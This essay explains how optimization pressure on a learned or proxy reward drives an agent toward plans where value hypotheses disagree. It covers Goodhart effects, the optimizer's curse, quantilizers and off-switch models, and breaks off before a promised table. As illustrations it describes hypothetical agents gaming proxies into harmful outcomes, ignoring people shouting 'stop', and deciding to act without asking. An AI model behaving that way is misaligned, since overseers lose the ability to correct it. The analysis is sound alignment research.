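# Why optimization pressure steers agents toward inputs where value hypotheses disagree

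## Learning what people value from examples, and what the examples leave open

In reward learning, a machine learning system works out from human feedback what it should aim for. For most real tasks, nobody knows how to write a good reward function by hand, meaning a rule that gives every outcome a score. People find it easier to show a robot how they want something done, or to pick the better of two attempts. The system collects such examples and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Each candidate is a reward hypothesis.

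Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulated a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. The reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features: the arm's distance from the laptop, its height above the table, its distance from the person, and how upright it holds the cup. This is written $R_w(\xi) = w \cdot \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of path $\xi$ and $w$ lists the weights. The robot does not know the weights, so it estimates them from demonstrations, assuming that people mostly show paths that score well under their own weights. But a teacher can attend to only so much at once, and someone who concentrates on the laptop may give the robot hardly any evidence about how much distance from the person matters.

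Suppose the furniture forces every demonstration to pass the person at about one metre. Hypothesis A gives that distance no weight, while hypothesis B adds half a point per metre. B therefore adds the same half point to every demonstration, so both hypotheses rank the demonstrations in the same order and the data can't distinguish them. Then somebody moves a chair, which opens a quicker path that passes twenty centimetres from the person. B adds only 0.1 points to this path, so relative to the demonstrations, it scores the path 0.4 points lower than A does. In general, the difference between two such hypotheses' scores for a path is $(w_A - w_B)\cdot\phi(\xi)$. It changes when paths differ in features that the hypotheses weigh differently, and otherwise stays constant.

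A and B are both data-consistent, meaning that they fit all the examples or feedback so far. Disagreement is the spread of the scores that data-consistent hypotheses give to the same input. For a set $H$ of them,

$$D(x) = \max_{h \in H} h(x) - \min_{h \in H} h(x),$$

and an input is ambiguous when $D(x)$ exceeds some tolerance $\varepsilon$. (The scores need a common scale first, since doubling every score, or adding a constant to all of them, changes no choice.) A query is a question that the agent puts to a person instead of acting on its own judgement. The coffee robot's query shows the teacher two paths that differ in their distance from the person, asks which is better, and tells the teacher to attend to that distance. In simulation, Merker and colleagues found that aiming the questions at poorly taught features beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few.

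More data of the same kind may not close the gap. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data. If two rules would lead a demonstrator to behave in exactly the same way, watching the demonstrator can't tell them apart. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an agent often doesn't need to know the true rule, because all the plausible rules may lead to the same outcome in its task. For example, a robot that only ever takes the one-metre path can stay uncertain about A and B forever without causing harm.

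### Tanks, insects and house cats

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, retells a version of the standard illustration, in which the US army built a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well on little data. The researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American tanks on cloudy days, and that the network was sorting the pictures by brightness. "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" both fit the data, and a photograph of an American tank in sunshine would have shown which one the network had learned.

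The neural net tank story is almost certainly untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 that disagree on nearly every detail, including the decade, the country, whether the tanks were Soviet or made of plywood, and whether the network was detecting clouds, shadows or the result of a darkroom accident. The story probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered asking after a talk in the early 1960s, when he suggested that the network might have learned to detect bright pictures. As far as anyone can tell, nobody followed up on his suggestion.

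The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol. The students worked through one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Because the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, they also helped identify the class. A classifier trained on the photographs was surprisingly accurate, but a map of which pixels mattered to its answers showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

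In both stories somebody collected the data carelessly, but the same problem can arise when nobody makes a mistake. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, gives an example. A classifier learns to tell cats from other things using pictures of only house cats and dogs, and then has to classify a wild cat. People know from the rest of their lives that wild cats are cats, but "cat" and "small domestic cat" fit the training pictures equally well. Any finite set of examples will leave some cases unsettled in this way.

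The same gap could be dangerous and hard to notice when the examples are about values instead of cats. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a training set of happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones. These examples fit the simple rule that human-shaped things are good if they proclaim happiness. A warehouse of cheerful animatronic dolls scores very well by that rule, and the people assembling the data could easily leave such dolls out because the right answer is too obvious to write down.

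### Asking only when necessary

Taylor and colleagues posed this as a research problem in 2016 and called it inductive ambiguity identification, where "inductive" refers to generalizing from examples. The task is to build a learner that detects when its training data leave a new case undetermined and asks a person about it, "querying the user only when necessary". Much of the difficulty is in limiting the questions, because a learner that asks about everything is safe but useless. Never asking saves the user's time, but sooner or later the learner will act on the wrong hypothesis. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that asks few questions and still meets a very strict guarantee that it makes no significant mistakes after a certain period.

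The MIRI talk gives the simplest picture of how such a learner might work. Given four positive and four negative points on a plane, the learner draws several boundaries, each of which separates the two groups correctly. If all the boundaries classify a new point the same way, the learner labels it. Otherwise, the learner asks for its label and discards the boundaries that the answer contradicts. Much of active learning, which studies how a learner should choose its questions, works this way. So does "knows what it knows" learning, a stricter framework in which a single wrong answer counts as failure.

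A learner that asks the user many questions can still miss the important one. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a tank classifier that has already settled on brightness and wants to locate the boundary exactly. It shows the user a series of grey images at intermediate levels of light. The baffled user labels each one "not a tank", and the classifier concludes that only very sunny pictures count. None of its questions test whether the label depends on tanks or on brightness. The learner should notice that the data also support a second hypothesis, which it can do only if that hypothesis is among those it considers. The coffee robot is given a list of candidate features in advance. Soares was worried about features that nobody had put on the list, and also about the opposite failure, in which a system spends its first week asking about irrelevant features such as wind patterns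 and asks whether brains matter only after the programmers have lost interest.

### What optimization adds

In all these examples, the new input comes from outside the system, as when someone gives a classifier a photograph. An agent that acts in the world instead searches through possible plans and carries out the one that scores best on a proxy for what people value.

Optimization pressure is how strongly a choice is selected for its score. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring the result of a search by the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, expressed as the base-two logarithm of one over that share. An outcome in the top millionth corresponds to about 20 bits, regardless of how much work the search took. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses another form of the same idea, keeping only the top fraction $\alpha$ of options by proxy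 score and letting $\alpha$ shrink towards zero.

Strong optimization pressure tends to select odd solutions. Edge instantiation means satisfying a stated goal through an extreme case that its author did not have in mind. The Alignment Forum's entry on *edge instantiation* uses an example from the sorcerer's apprentice. You tell an agent to fill a cauldron, expecting it to use about four buckets of water, and it floods the workshop because the score you gave it kept rising with the amount of water. You add a rule that the agent may move no more than 50 kilograms, so it builds helpers that weigh less than that, and they flood the workshop. According to the entry, the problem is more than a vague instruction. An agent that picked at random among all the things that count as filling a cauldron would surprise you sometimes, but one that picks the highest-scoring option will surprise you systematically.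 Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation that when a score depends on only some of the variables, maximizing it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

Economists described a related problem much earlier. Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as occurring when the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapses under optimization. It distinguishes four kinds, which Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates with basketball, using height as a proxy for skill.

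The regressional effect requires only a noisy proxy. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer will probably play worse than the best player, who may be 6′3″. The optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to disappoint, is an example of this effect. The extremal effect appears when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. The causal effect occurs when someone pursues a goal by changing something that correlates with it but doesn't cause it, like a person who takes up basketball in order to grow taller. The adversarial effect requires other people with aims of their own. Once height gets players chosen, hopeful players lie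 about their height.

Of these, the extremal effect is closest to the wild cat example. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a version in which someone fits a simple curve to data from an ordinary range, where the more complicated terms are too small to notice, and then selects for values far outside that range. A straight line and a gently bending curve both fit the data within the range but diverge outside it. They are two data-consistent hypotheses, and the selection leads to inputs where they disagree. The adversarial case matches this description less well, because someone can still lie to a scout who has a single rule and no doubts about it.

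In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on a proxy reward in many small simulated worlds, mostly grids, trees and random graphs of states. They measured the true reward as they increased the optimization pressure, and in 19.3% of the experiments it first rose and then fell. This figure depends on how they sampled the worlds and rewards, and their proxies were blends of two random reward functions, with nothing learned from people, so it is weak evidence of how often a learned reward would fail. It does show that the effect is common but not universal, so any account that makes the effect inevitable would have to explain why it didn't occur in the other experiments.

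Developers of language models train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then tune the language model to score well on it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that limited preference data cannot separate the true reward from wrong alternatives. For instance, a rule that favours long answers may predict people's choices well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the effect of tuning as a distribution shift, in which the model produces a different population of answers from the one people judged. These new answers can be of kinds that the feedback barely constrains.

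Such a shift also undermines the usual guarantees that a learner will rarely need to ask questions. Taylor and colleagues observed that most active-learning methods assume either a very simple set of hypotheses or new cases that come from the same source as the old ones. In their counterexample, the Soviets learn that the tank classifier is in use and start disguising their tanks as American ones, so the pictures come to depend on the classifier's own behaviour. When an agent chooses its own plans, the same dependence arises without an adversary, because the agent's search determines which cases come up.

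Suppose that one plan in a thousand is ambiguous. If the agent encounters plans at random, it has to ask about one in a thousand, and a person could keep up with that. If the agent instead searches a million plans for the best one, about a thousand of them are ambiguous, and it has to ask if any of those ranks first. We can't use the rate of ambiguity among ordinary plans to predict how often this will happen, because the rate among top-ranked plans could be close to zero or close to one.

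## How choosing the best plan selects for disagreement

A search for the best plan can end on an ambiguous one for three reasons. The plan may lie far out in a direction the data didn't cover, so the agent is extrapolating. Its score may contain a large positive error, which is the regressional effect again. Or ambiguous plans may be more common near the top of the ranking than in the middle, so stricter selection picks them more often. These mechanisms are often grouped together as Goodhart's law, but each depends on a different condition, and a fix for one can leave the others in place.

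### Extrapolation

The coffee robot scores a path with $w \cdot \phi$, the weighted sum of its features. After some demonstrations, the robot's remaining uncertainty is a probability distribution over the weights, known as the posterior. It has a mean $\bar w$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which lists how uncertain each weight is and how the weights vary together. The expected score of a path is $\bar w \cdot \phi$, and the variance of its score across the hypotheses is

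$$\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot \phi) = \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi.$$

Like disagreement, the variance measures how far apart the hypotheses' scores are, but it gives less weight to implausible hypotheses. Doubling every feature of a path doubles its expected score and quadruples its variance.

The variance of a path's score depends on what the data covered. Suppose a teacher rates some paths, each rating has noise of variance 1, and the robot starts with a variance of 1 for every weight. Each feature is measured as a departure from some standard path, and each example varies only one feature. If the squared departures in height add up to 99, the variance of the height weight falls to $1/(1+99) = 0.01$. If no example changes the distance from the person, the weight on that distance keeps its variance of 1. A path that departs from the standard only in height, by ten units, then has a score variance of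 $100 \times 0.01 = 1$, while a path that departs only in distance from the person, also by ten units, has a score variance of 100.

Curved relationships make this worse, because when the features include the square of a quantity, the variance can grow with that quantity's fourth power. This is why the straight line and the slight curve in Manheim and Garrabrant's example separate so quickly outside the data.

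Distance alone doesn't produce disagreement, though. Suppose each plan has two features, smiles and wellbeing, which were equal in all the data. Hypothesis A scores a plan by its smiles and hypothesis B by its wellbeing. Both fit the data, so the agent gives each a probability of one half and ranks plans by their expected score.

| Plan (smiles, wellbeing) | Score under A | Score under B | Expected score | Disagreement |
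|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| (20, 0) | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| (8, 0) | 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

If the first three plans are available, the agent picks (20, 0), the only one on which A and B disagree. If (8, 0) replaces (20, 0), the agent picks (6, 6), where they agree. In this example the variance formula reduces to a quarter of the squared difference between smiles and wellbeing. The variance is 100 for (20, 0) and zero for (6, 6), even though (6, 6) may also be far beyond anything in the data.

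The pull towards disagreement depends on which plans are feasible. Suppose the agent has 20 units of resources, and a bare smile, with no wellbeing behind it, takes 1 unit to produce. A unit of real wellbeing brings its own smile and takes $c$ units. Spending everything on bare smiles gives an expected score of 10, and spending everything on wellbeing gives $20/c$, so the agent chooses bare smiles whenever $c$ is greater than 2. Having more resources makes the disagreement larger if $c$ is above 2, but it doesn't move this threshold, so there is still no disagreement if $c$ is below 2. Greater capability changes the choice only if it changes how much wellbeing requires relative to bare smiles, for instance because the agent discovers a more efficient way to produce smiles and no equally efficient way to make people well.

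The shape of the feasible set matters just as much. Suppose the agent can reach every plan inside a circle around (0, 0), so that maximizing one feature means giving up the other. The plan with the highest expected score then has equal smiles and wellbeing, however large the circle is. Even when the agent optimizes as hard as it can, it chooses a plan on which its hypotheses agree. Extrapolation therefore requires that the hypotheses differ along an uncovered direction, that feasible plans exist far out in that direction, and that the expected score favors going there. The first two conditions are probably common, but the third can fail.

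The hypotheses can also agree where all of them are wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant describe wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. If every hypothesis relies on the gauge, they will all be wrong about a storm in the same way. Measuring disagreement can't reveal this kind of shared error, called a common-mode error.

### What happens to values that the proxy leaves out

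In the smiles example, wellbeing at least had an average weight of one half. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what happens when a proxy gives some things no weight. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and keeps changing the world to increase that proxy.

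They proved that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If some missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy score, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy score, so the state could not have been final.

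Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and wellbeing, for a true total of 16. As it shifts resources toward the proxy, the true total first rises to 20, when all four quantities equal 5. If it continues until diversity and wellbeing reach zero, revenue and engagement quality rise to about 7.1 each and the true total falls to 14.1, even though the proxy score has risen throughout. In their simulations, every choice of two attributes for the proxy eventually led to a loss.

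A missing attribute at its minimum isn't always a disaster, so they also worked out when the loss has no limit. Their condition is that, for any given level of true utility, pushing the world far enough in any direction either exhausts the available resources or drops true utility below that level. (Mathematically, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact.) When this condition holds and some missing attribute can fall low enough, optimizing the proxy eventually drives true utility below any given level. When it fails, there is some proxy that a robot can optimize forever while true utility keeps returning to a decent level.

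Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* points out that "low enough" matters a lot here. In its example, we care about the sum of happiness and beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness, and neither can go below zero. Resources allow any state with $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, where $x$ is happiness and $y$ is beauty. Maximizing the proxy leads to about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each. The compactness condition holds in both cases. Neth also notes that the condition rules out any true utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and an agent can surely do harm in a world where such a limit exists.

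Neth's replacement condition is simpler. Suppose some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every feasible state where it is at its minimum is worse than today's. Then an agent that fully optimizes the proxy will leave us worse off than if it had done nothing. This seems like the right condition to check, because it depends on the attribute's actual minimum and our actual starting point. But it covers only the end of the process, so we can't use it to work out how much the agent can optimize before the losses begin.

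In these results the robot has one proxy and no doubts about it, so there are no competing hypotheses. Disagreement enters once the robot considers that an attribute missing from the proxy might matter. A hypothesis that ignores diversity and one that counts it will agree while diversity stays constant and diverge as the robot uses it up. Even a little doubt changes the outcome. If the recommender gives diversity and wellbeing an average weight of 0.2 and the other two attributes a weight of 1, it stops with about 1.4 each of diversity and wellbeing and a true total of 16.6, a slight improvement on the starting point. But with the straight-line budget from the smiles example, even a weight of one half didn't save wellbeing. The theorem no longer applies once the average weight is above zero, but how much of the attribute is protected depends on how steeply the costs rise. The attribute also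 has to be on the robot's list to get any weight.

A third result doesn't rely on a list of attributes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that incompetence is usually harmless. A humanoid robot running a random neural network will just fall over. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function will rearrange the world into whatever state scores highest, and almost all such states are bad for us. They ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. Their lower bound is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by $1/p$, where $p$ is the chance that a capable agent can bring about a given outcome. The factor of $1/p$ arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent can reach. If it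 can reach only one outcome in a million, the designer has to specify about a million safe ones to be confident that the agent can reach one of them.

This bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about the value of any other, so the hypotheses disagree about every outcome that nobody has described. In the linear model, at the opposite extreme, the answer to one question, whether (20, 0) is better than (6, 6), would determine the score of every possible plan. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes come in groups of equal value. They argue that grouping won't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally easy to reach, so the multiplier stays large. But this version still assumes that the groups are independent of each other, and human values aren't. Someone who tells an agent not to cause a blackout in one city has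 also told it a good deal about other cities, and something about hospitals and water supplies. The bound describes what happens if values generalize badly, and how badly they generalize is an empirical question.

### Selection for error

When the agent in the smiles example picks (20, 0), it expects a score of 10. If the two hypotheses really are equally likely, it gets 20 half the time and 0 the other half, so its expectation is correct on average, though people may hate the gamble. The optimizer's curse is different because the option with the highest estimated score tends to score lower than estimated.

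Suppose that option $i$ has a true value $\mu_i$ and that the agent has an estimate $V_i$ with no bias, so that the average error for any single option is zero. The agent picks the option with the highest estimate, which we can call $a$. Let $b$ be the option that is truly best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the argument by James Smith and Robert Winkler, the decision analysts who described the curse in 2006:

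$$V_a - \mu_a \;\ge\; V_a - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b.$$

The first step holds because $b$ is truly at least as good as $a$, and the second because $a$ has at least as high an estimate as $b$. The right side is the error for one particular option, which we could have named before seeing any estimates, so it averages zero. The left side is the agent's disappointment, so that must average zero or more. The bias comes from choosing between the estimates, even if each estimate is unbiased.

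With three equally valuable options and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the average disappointment is 0.85. With ten options it is 1.54. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about 2 for thirty options.

For larger searches there is a simple bound on the largest of $N$ errors $X_1, \dots, X_N$, each with a normal distribution and standard deviation $\sigma$. For any positive $t$,

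$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max X_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t \max X_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t X_i}\big] = N e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}[\max X_i] \le (\ln N)/t + t\sigma^2/2$, and choosing $t$ to minimize the right-hand side gives a bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, notes that this bound holds even if the errors aren't independent. For ten options the bound is 2.15, well above the true value of 1.54, but it becomes more accurate as $N$ grows if the errors are independent.

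The bound grows very slowly, from $3.7\sigma$ for a thousand options to $5.3\sigma$ for a million. If errors were always normal with the same standard deviation, even an enormous search would lead to fairly mild disappointment. But if the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks only like $1/x^2$, the typical largest error grows like $\sqrt N$, so going from a thousand options to a million makes it about 32 times larger.

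Two things weaken the curse. One is real differences between the options. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, calculated the disappointment for three options whose true values are one unit apart, with errors of standard deviation 1. It is 0.54, and the agent picks the right option 73% of the time. At three units apart, it falls to 0.07. (A mistake in their simulation had originally made the curse look much milder, with 0.22 in place of 0.54.)

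The effect also depends on how correlated the errors are. An error that raises every option's estimate by the same amount doesn't change which option is chosen. Suppose two equally good options each have an even chance of a high or a low estimate. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is high 75% of the time. If the errors always match, this happens only 50% of the time, and the chosen option is, on average, as good as estimated. Hartigan (2014), in *Bounding the maximum of dependent random variables*, proved a lower bound on the largest error. The bound matches $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ when the errors are independent and weakens as they become more correlated.

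The curse steers the agent towards ambiguous inputs only when some options have much larger errors than others. When every option has the same error spread, the agent is too optimistic about its choice, but this doesn't change which option it chooses. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that in this case a higher proxy score still means a higher true value on average, so the top-scoring option remains the best bet.

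Yudkowsky gives an example in which an agent has ten options. Five are worth 10, and the agent's estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20, and the errors have a standard deviation of 100. The highest estimate among the good options will usually be around 12. A given bad option beats that if its error exceeds about 32, which happens 37% of the time, so the chance that all five fall short is about $0.63^5$, or 10%. The agent therefore chooses a bad option about 90% of the time. The highest estimate among the bad options averages about 96, even though each is worth −20.

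The same thing can happen with learned rewards. Suppose an agent treats one of the hypotheses that fit the data as if it were the truth. Its score for a plan then contains an error that tends to be larger when the hypotheses disagree more about that plan. Picking the highest-scoring plan will favour high-disagreement plans, just as it favours the five bad options here, even if high-disagreement plans are worse on average.

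Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start with a prior, meaning a probability distribution for the true values before the agent sees any estimates, and to combine it with the estimates by Bayes' rule. With normal distributions, this shrinks each estimate towards the prior mean $m$:

$$\hat\mu_i = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_i^2}\,(V_i - m),$$

where $\tau$ is the spread of the true values and $\sigma_i$ is the spread of the error for option $i$. Apply this to the ten options. Their true values have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15. A good option with an estimate of 12.3 barely moves, to 12.0, because its estimate is reliable. A bad option with an estimate of 96 drops to about −3. It would need an estimate of nearly 800 to win, almost eight standard deviations above its average.

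This works even when the distributions aren't normal. An unbiased estimate is correct on average for a given true value, but the agent knows only the estimates when it chooses. It therefore needs a number that is correct on average given those estimates, which is the posterior mean $\mathbb{E}[\mu_i \mid V_1, \dots, V_N]$. The agent's choice depends only on the estimates, which the posterior mean already takes into account, so learning that it picked option $a$ adds no information about how good $a$ is. The average disappointment is then exactly zero, no matter how many options the agent searched.

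This assumes a correct prior and correct error sizes. If the agent thinks the bad options have errors of 10 when they are really 100, it shrinks the estimate of 96 only to about 65 and still picks the bad option. Ben-Haim asks where these distributions should come from. One answer is to estimate them from the options themselves, since the spread of the estimates is evidence about the spread of the true values. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that both Smith and Winkler and a very similar article a year later took this approach. It works best with many comparable options, and an agent considering something without precedent has few.

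Even a perfect prior doesn't remove extrapolation. The agent in the smiles example averages correctly over its hypotheses and still picks (20, 0). So an agent can avoid the optimizer's curse and still choose the plans its hypotheses disagree about most, when those plans have the highest expected score.

### Concentration near the top of the ranking

The third mechanism involves only counting, and it applies to any cause of ambiguity. Suppose that a share $p$ of ordinary options is ambiguous, and that the agent picks at random from the top fraction $q$ by score. The ambiguous options in that top fraction can't outnumber all the ambiguous options there are, so the chance that the agent picks one is at most

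$$\frac{p}{q}.$$

In the earlier case of a million plans with a thousand ambiguous ones, $p$ is 0.1%. At most 1% of the 100,000 plans in the top 10% can be ambiguous. In the top 1%, the limit is 10%. The top 0.1% contains only a thousand plans, and all of them could be ambiguous, so the bound no longer excludes anything. A quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from a top fraction of its options, gets its safety guarantee from this kind of bound.

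A similar bound holds for an agent that draws $N$ ordinary options and takes the best. The winner can be ambiguous only if at least one of the $N$ options is. The chance of that is $1 - (1-p)^N$, which is at most $Np$. With $p$ still at 0.1%, the bound is about 1% for the best of ten options, 9.5% for the best of a hundred and 63% for the best of a thousand.

The chance that the winner is ambiguous reaches this limit when every ambiguous option scores higher than every unambiguous one, because an ambiguous option then wins whenever the sample contains one. If ambiguity is unrelated to the score, the chance stays at $p$ however many options the agent draws. If ambiguous options always score lowest, the chance falls towards zero as the agent draws more options.

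The cases in between follow from a formula by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They studied language models that agree with a user's false beliefs, and asked when selecting answers by a learned reward makes this more common. Let $U$ be the share of ordinary answers that score no higher than a given answer. Taking the best of $N$ changes how often that answer appears by a factor of

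$$N\,U^{N-1}.$$

For an answer at the top, $U$ is 1 and the factor is $N$, which gives the bound $Np$. For an answer in the middle, with $N = 10$, the factor is about 0.02. A property such as agreement or ambiguity becomes more or less common depending on the average of this factor over the answers that have it.

Suppose the ambiguous options are spread evenly over the top half of the ranking. Their average factor is then just under 2, so even an unlimited search only doubles the chance of picking one, from 0.1% to 0.2%. If they are spread evenly over the top 1%, the chance can rise to 10%. In both cases the chance eventually levels off, because there are also unambiguous options at the very top.

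That is no longer true if the scores of ambiguous options are more spread out. Suppose all scores are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and the standard deviation is 1 for unambiguous options and 2 for ambiguous ones, which again make up one in a thousand.

| Options kept | Share that is ambiguous | Upper limit $p/q$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Top 1 in 44 | 0.7% | 4% |
| Top 1 in 700 | 5% | 71% |
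| Top 1 in 18,000 | 42% | no limit |
| Top 1 in 150,000 | 96% | no limit |

Under moderate selection, the bound greatly overstates the problem, but as selection gets stronger, almost every surviving option is ambiguous. Errors of unequal size can give ambiguous options this wider spread of scores, as in Yudkowsky's example. So can extrapolation, since plans that push an uncertain feature far in either direction may score very well or very badly. This is probably the main way the three mechanisms combine, although any cause of the wider spread is enough to concentrate selection on ambiguous options.

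Both bounds also require the agent to choose among ordinary options. A person can estimate $p$ by drawing plans from some source and checking how often they are ambiguous, but the estimate doesn't cover plans that the source would practically never produce. If the agent builds its plans step by step towards a high score, or improves them by following the slope of the reward, no value of $N$ measures how far it has searched. Someone might have to draw an astronomical number of ordinary plans to find one as good, and $Np$ is then useless as a limit.

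The bound $Np$, the number of plans drawn times the fraction of ordinary plans that are ambiguous, is often useless for large searches. With a million draws, it stays under 1% only if fewer than one ordinary plan in a hundred million is ambiguous, and confirming a rate that low would take hundreds of millions of checks. At any higher rate, whether the search picks an ambiguous plan depends on how ambiguity relates to score, and that relation has to be measured for the particular reward and source of plans.

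Measuring how common a property becomes under weak selection can give the wrong answer about strong selection. Shapira and colleagues also analysed the more common way of tuning a language model, which multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the optimization pressure. When $\beta$ is small, a property that an answer either has or lacks becomes more common if answers that have it get a higher reward on average. When $\beta$ is large, a few rare answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh all the rest and reverse the direction of the change.

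The same reversal happens when an agent keeps a top fraction of options. In a modified version of the last example, ambiguous options score 1 point lower on average than the others but still have twice the spread. Keeping the top half of all options reduces the ambiguous share from 0.1% to 0.06%, but keeping the top 1 in 600,000 raises it to 82%.

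## The view that a strong optimizer meets ambiguity almost everywhere it wants to go

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, expects a powerful agent to routinely encounter these mechanisms at their worst, as he argues in Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*. The name combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, and it refers to the tendency of an agent that optimizes a proxy hard enough to end up where the proxy most overstates true value.

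### The estimate, the target and the values

The argument uses three quantities. $V$ is what people truly value. $T$ is the formal target, the rule that designers give the agent for working out what to value. $U$ is the agent's current estimate of $T$. For any plan, the gap between the agent's score and the plan's real value has two parts:

$$U - V = (U - T) + (T - V).$$

The first part comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks as the agent learns. The second comes from the designers' mistakes in defining the target, so it would stay the same size even if the agent learned everything about $T$. Suppose the designers define $T$ as the rating a person watching through a camera would give. An agent could learn to predict that rating perfectly, including for staged smiles, and $T$ would still differ from $V$ wherever the camera misleads the viewer.

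One proposed safeguard is moral uncertainty, which in AI research means giving an agent an uncertain utility function. Yudkowsky, in *Moral uncertainty*, gives the example of an agent for which eating cake is worth €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. This agent has a reason to study political history but not to ask anyone whether they like cake, because the designers' definition of the target determines what counts as evidence about it.

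An agent with a more sensible target could avoid plans whose value under $T$ is uncertain, or ask about them. We might hope that its uncertainty about $T$ will be high wherever $U$ departs from $V$, since the uncertainty and the gap may both result from something the designers forgot to tell it. This hope is reasonable for gaps like the wild cat in the first section, where the examples leave the answer open and a good learner can notice that.

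Yudkowsky replies that a wide search will find the exceptions. In some places the agent has underestimated its uncertainty about $T$. In others it knows $T$ very well, but $T$ is wrong. Either way, the agent is confident and doesn't ask.

A warning can be very accurate and still fail in this way. Suppose an agent searches a million plans whose true values have a standard deviation of 1. It scores nearly all of them correctly, but its scores for a thousand plans contain errors with a standard deviation of 10. If a warning catches 99% of those thousand and the agent discards them, ten faulty plans remain. The best correctly scored plan is worth about 4.9, and the chance that at least one of the ten scores higher is 98%. If the warning catches 99.9%, only one faulty plan remains, and the agent picks it 31% of the time. But if the agent then searches ten million plans, ten faulty ones get through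 again, and the chance that it picks one rises to 97%.

So this step follows from the mechanisms in the previous section, provided the missed errors are large. If they had a standard deviation of 1, the agent would pick one of the ten less than 1% of the time.

### What happens when the agent finishes learning

Arbital gives an example in which designers define human values in terms of human brains. At first the agent knows that it knows little about brains. Brains produce behaviour, so when people warn it that killing the housecat is bad, it treats the warning as evidence about $T$ and spares the cat. Later it scans a brain with molecular nanotechnology and settles every question about $T$. Under the designers' definition, the best outcome turns out to be giving people heroin, because that is what brains "maximally want". People shout "stop!", but the agent already knows everything about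 brains that $T$ depends on, so the shouting doesn't change its estimate and it carries on.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. If the person allows the action exactly when it benefits them, proposing is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

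Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Russell in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's belief about the hotel's value to her is spread evenly over a range. He can ask her before booking, but Neth points out that he might mishear her answer. The last column below gives the share of misheard answers above which Rob does better by booking without asking.

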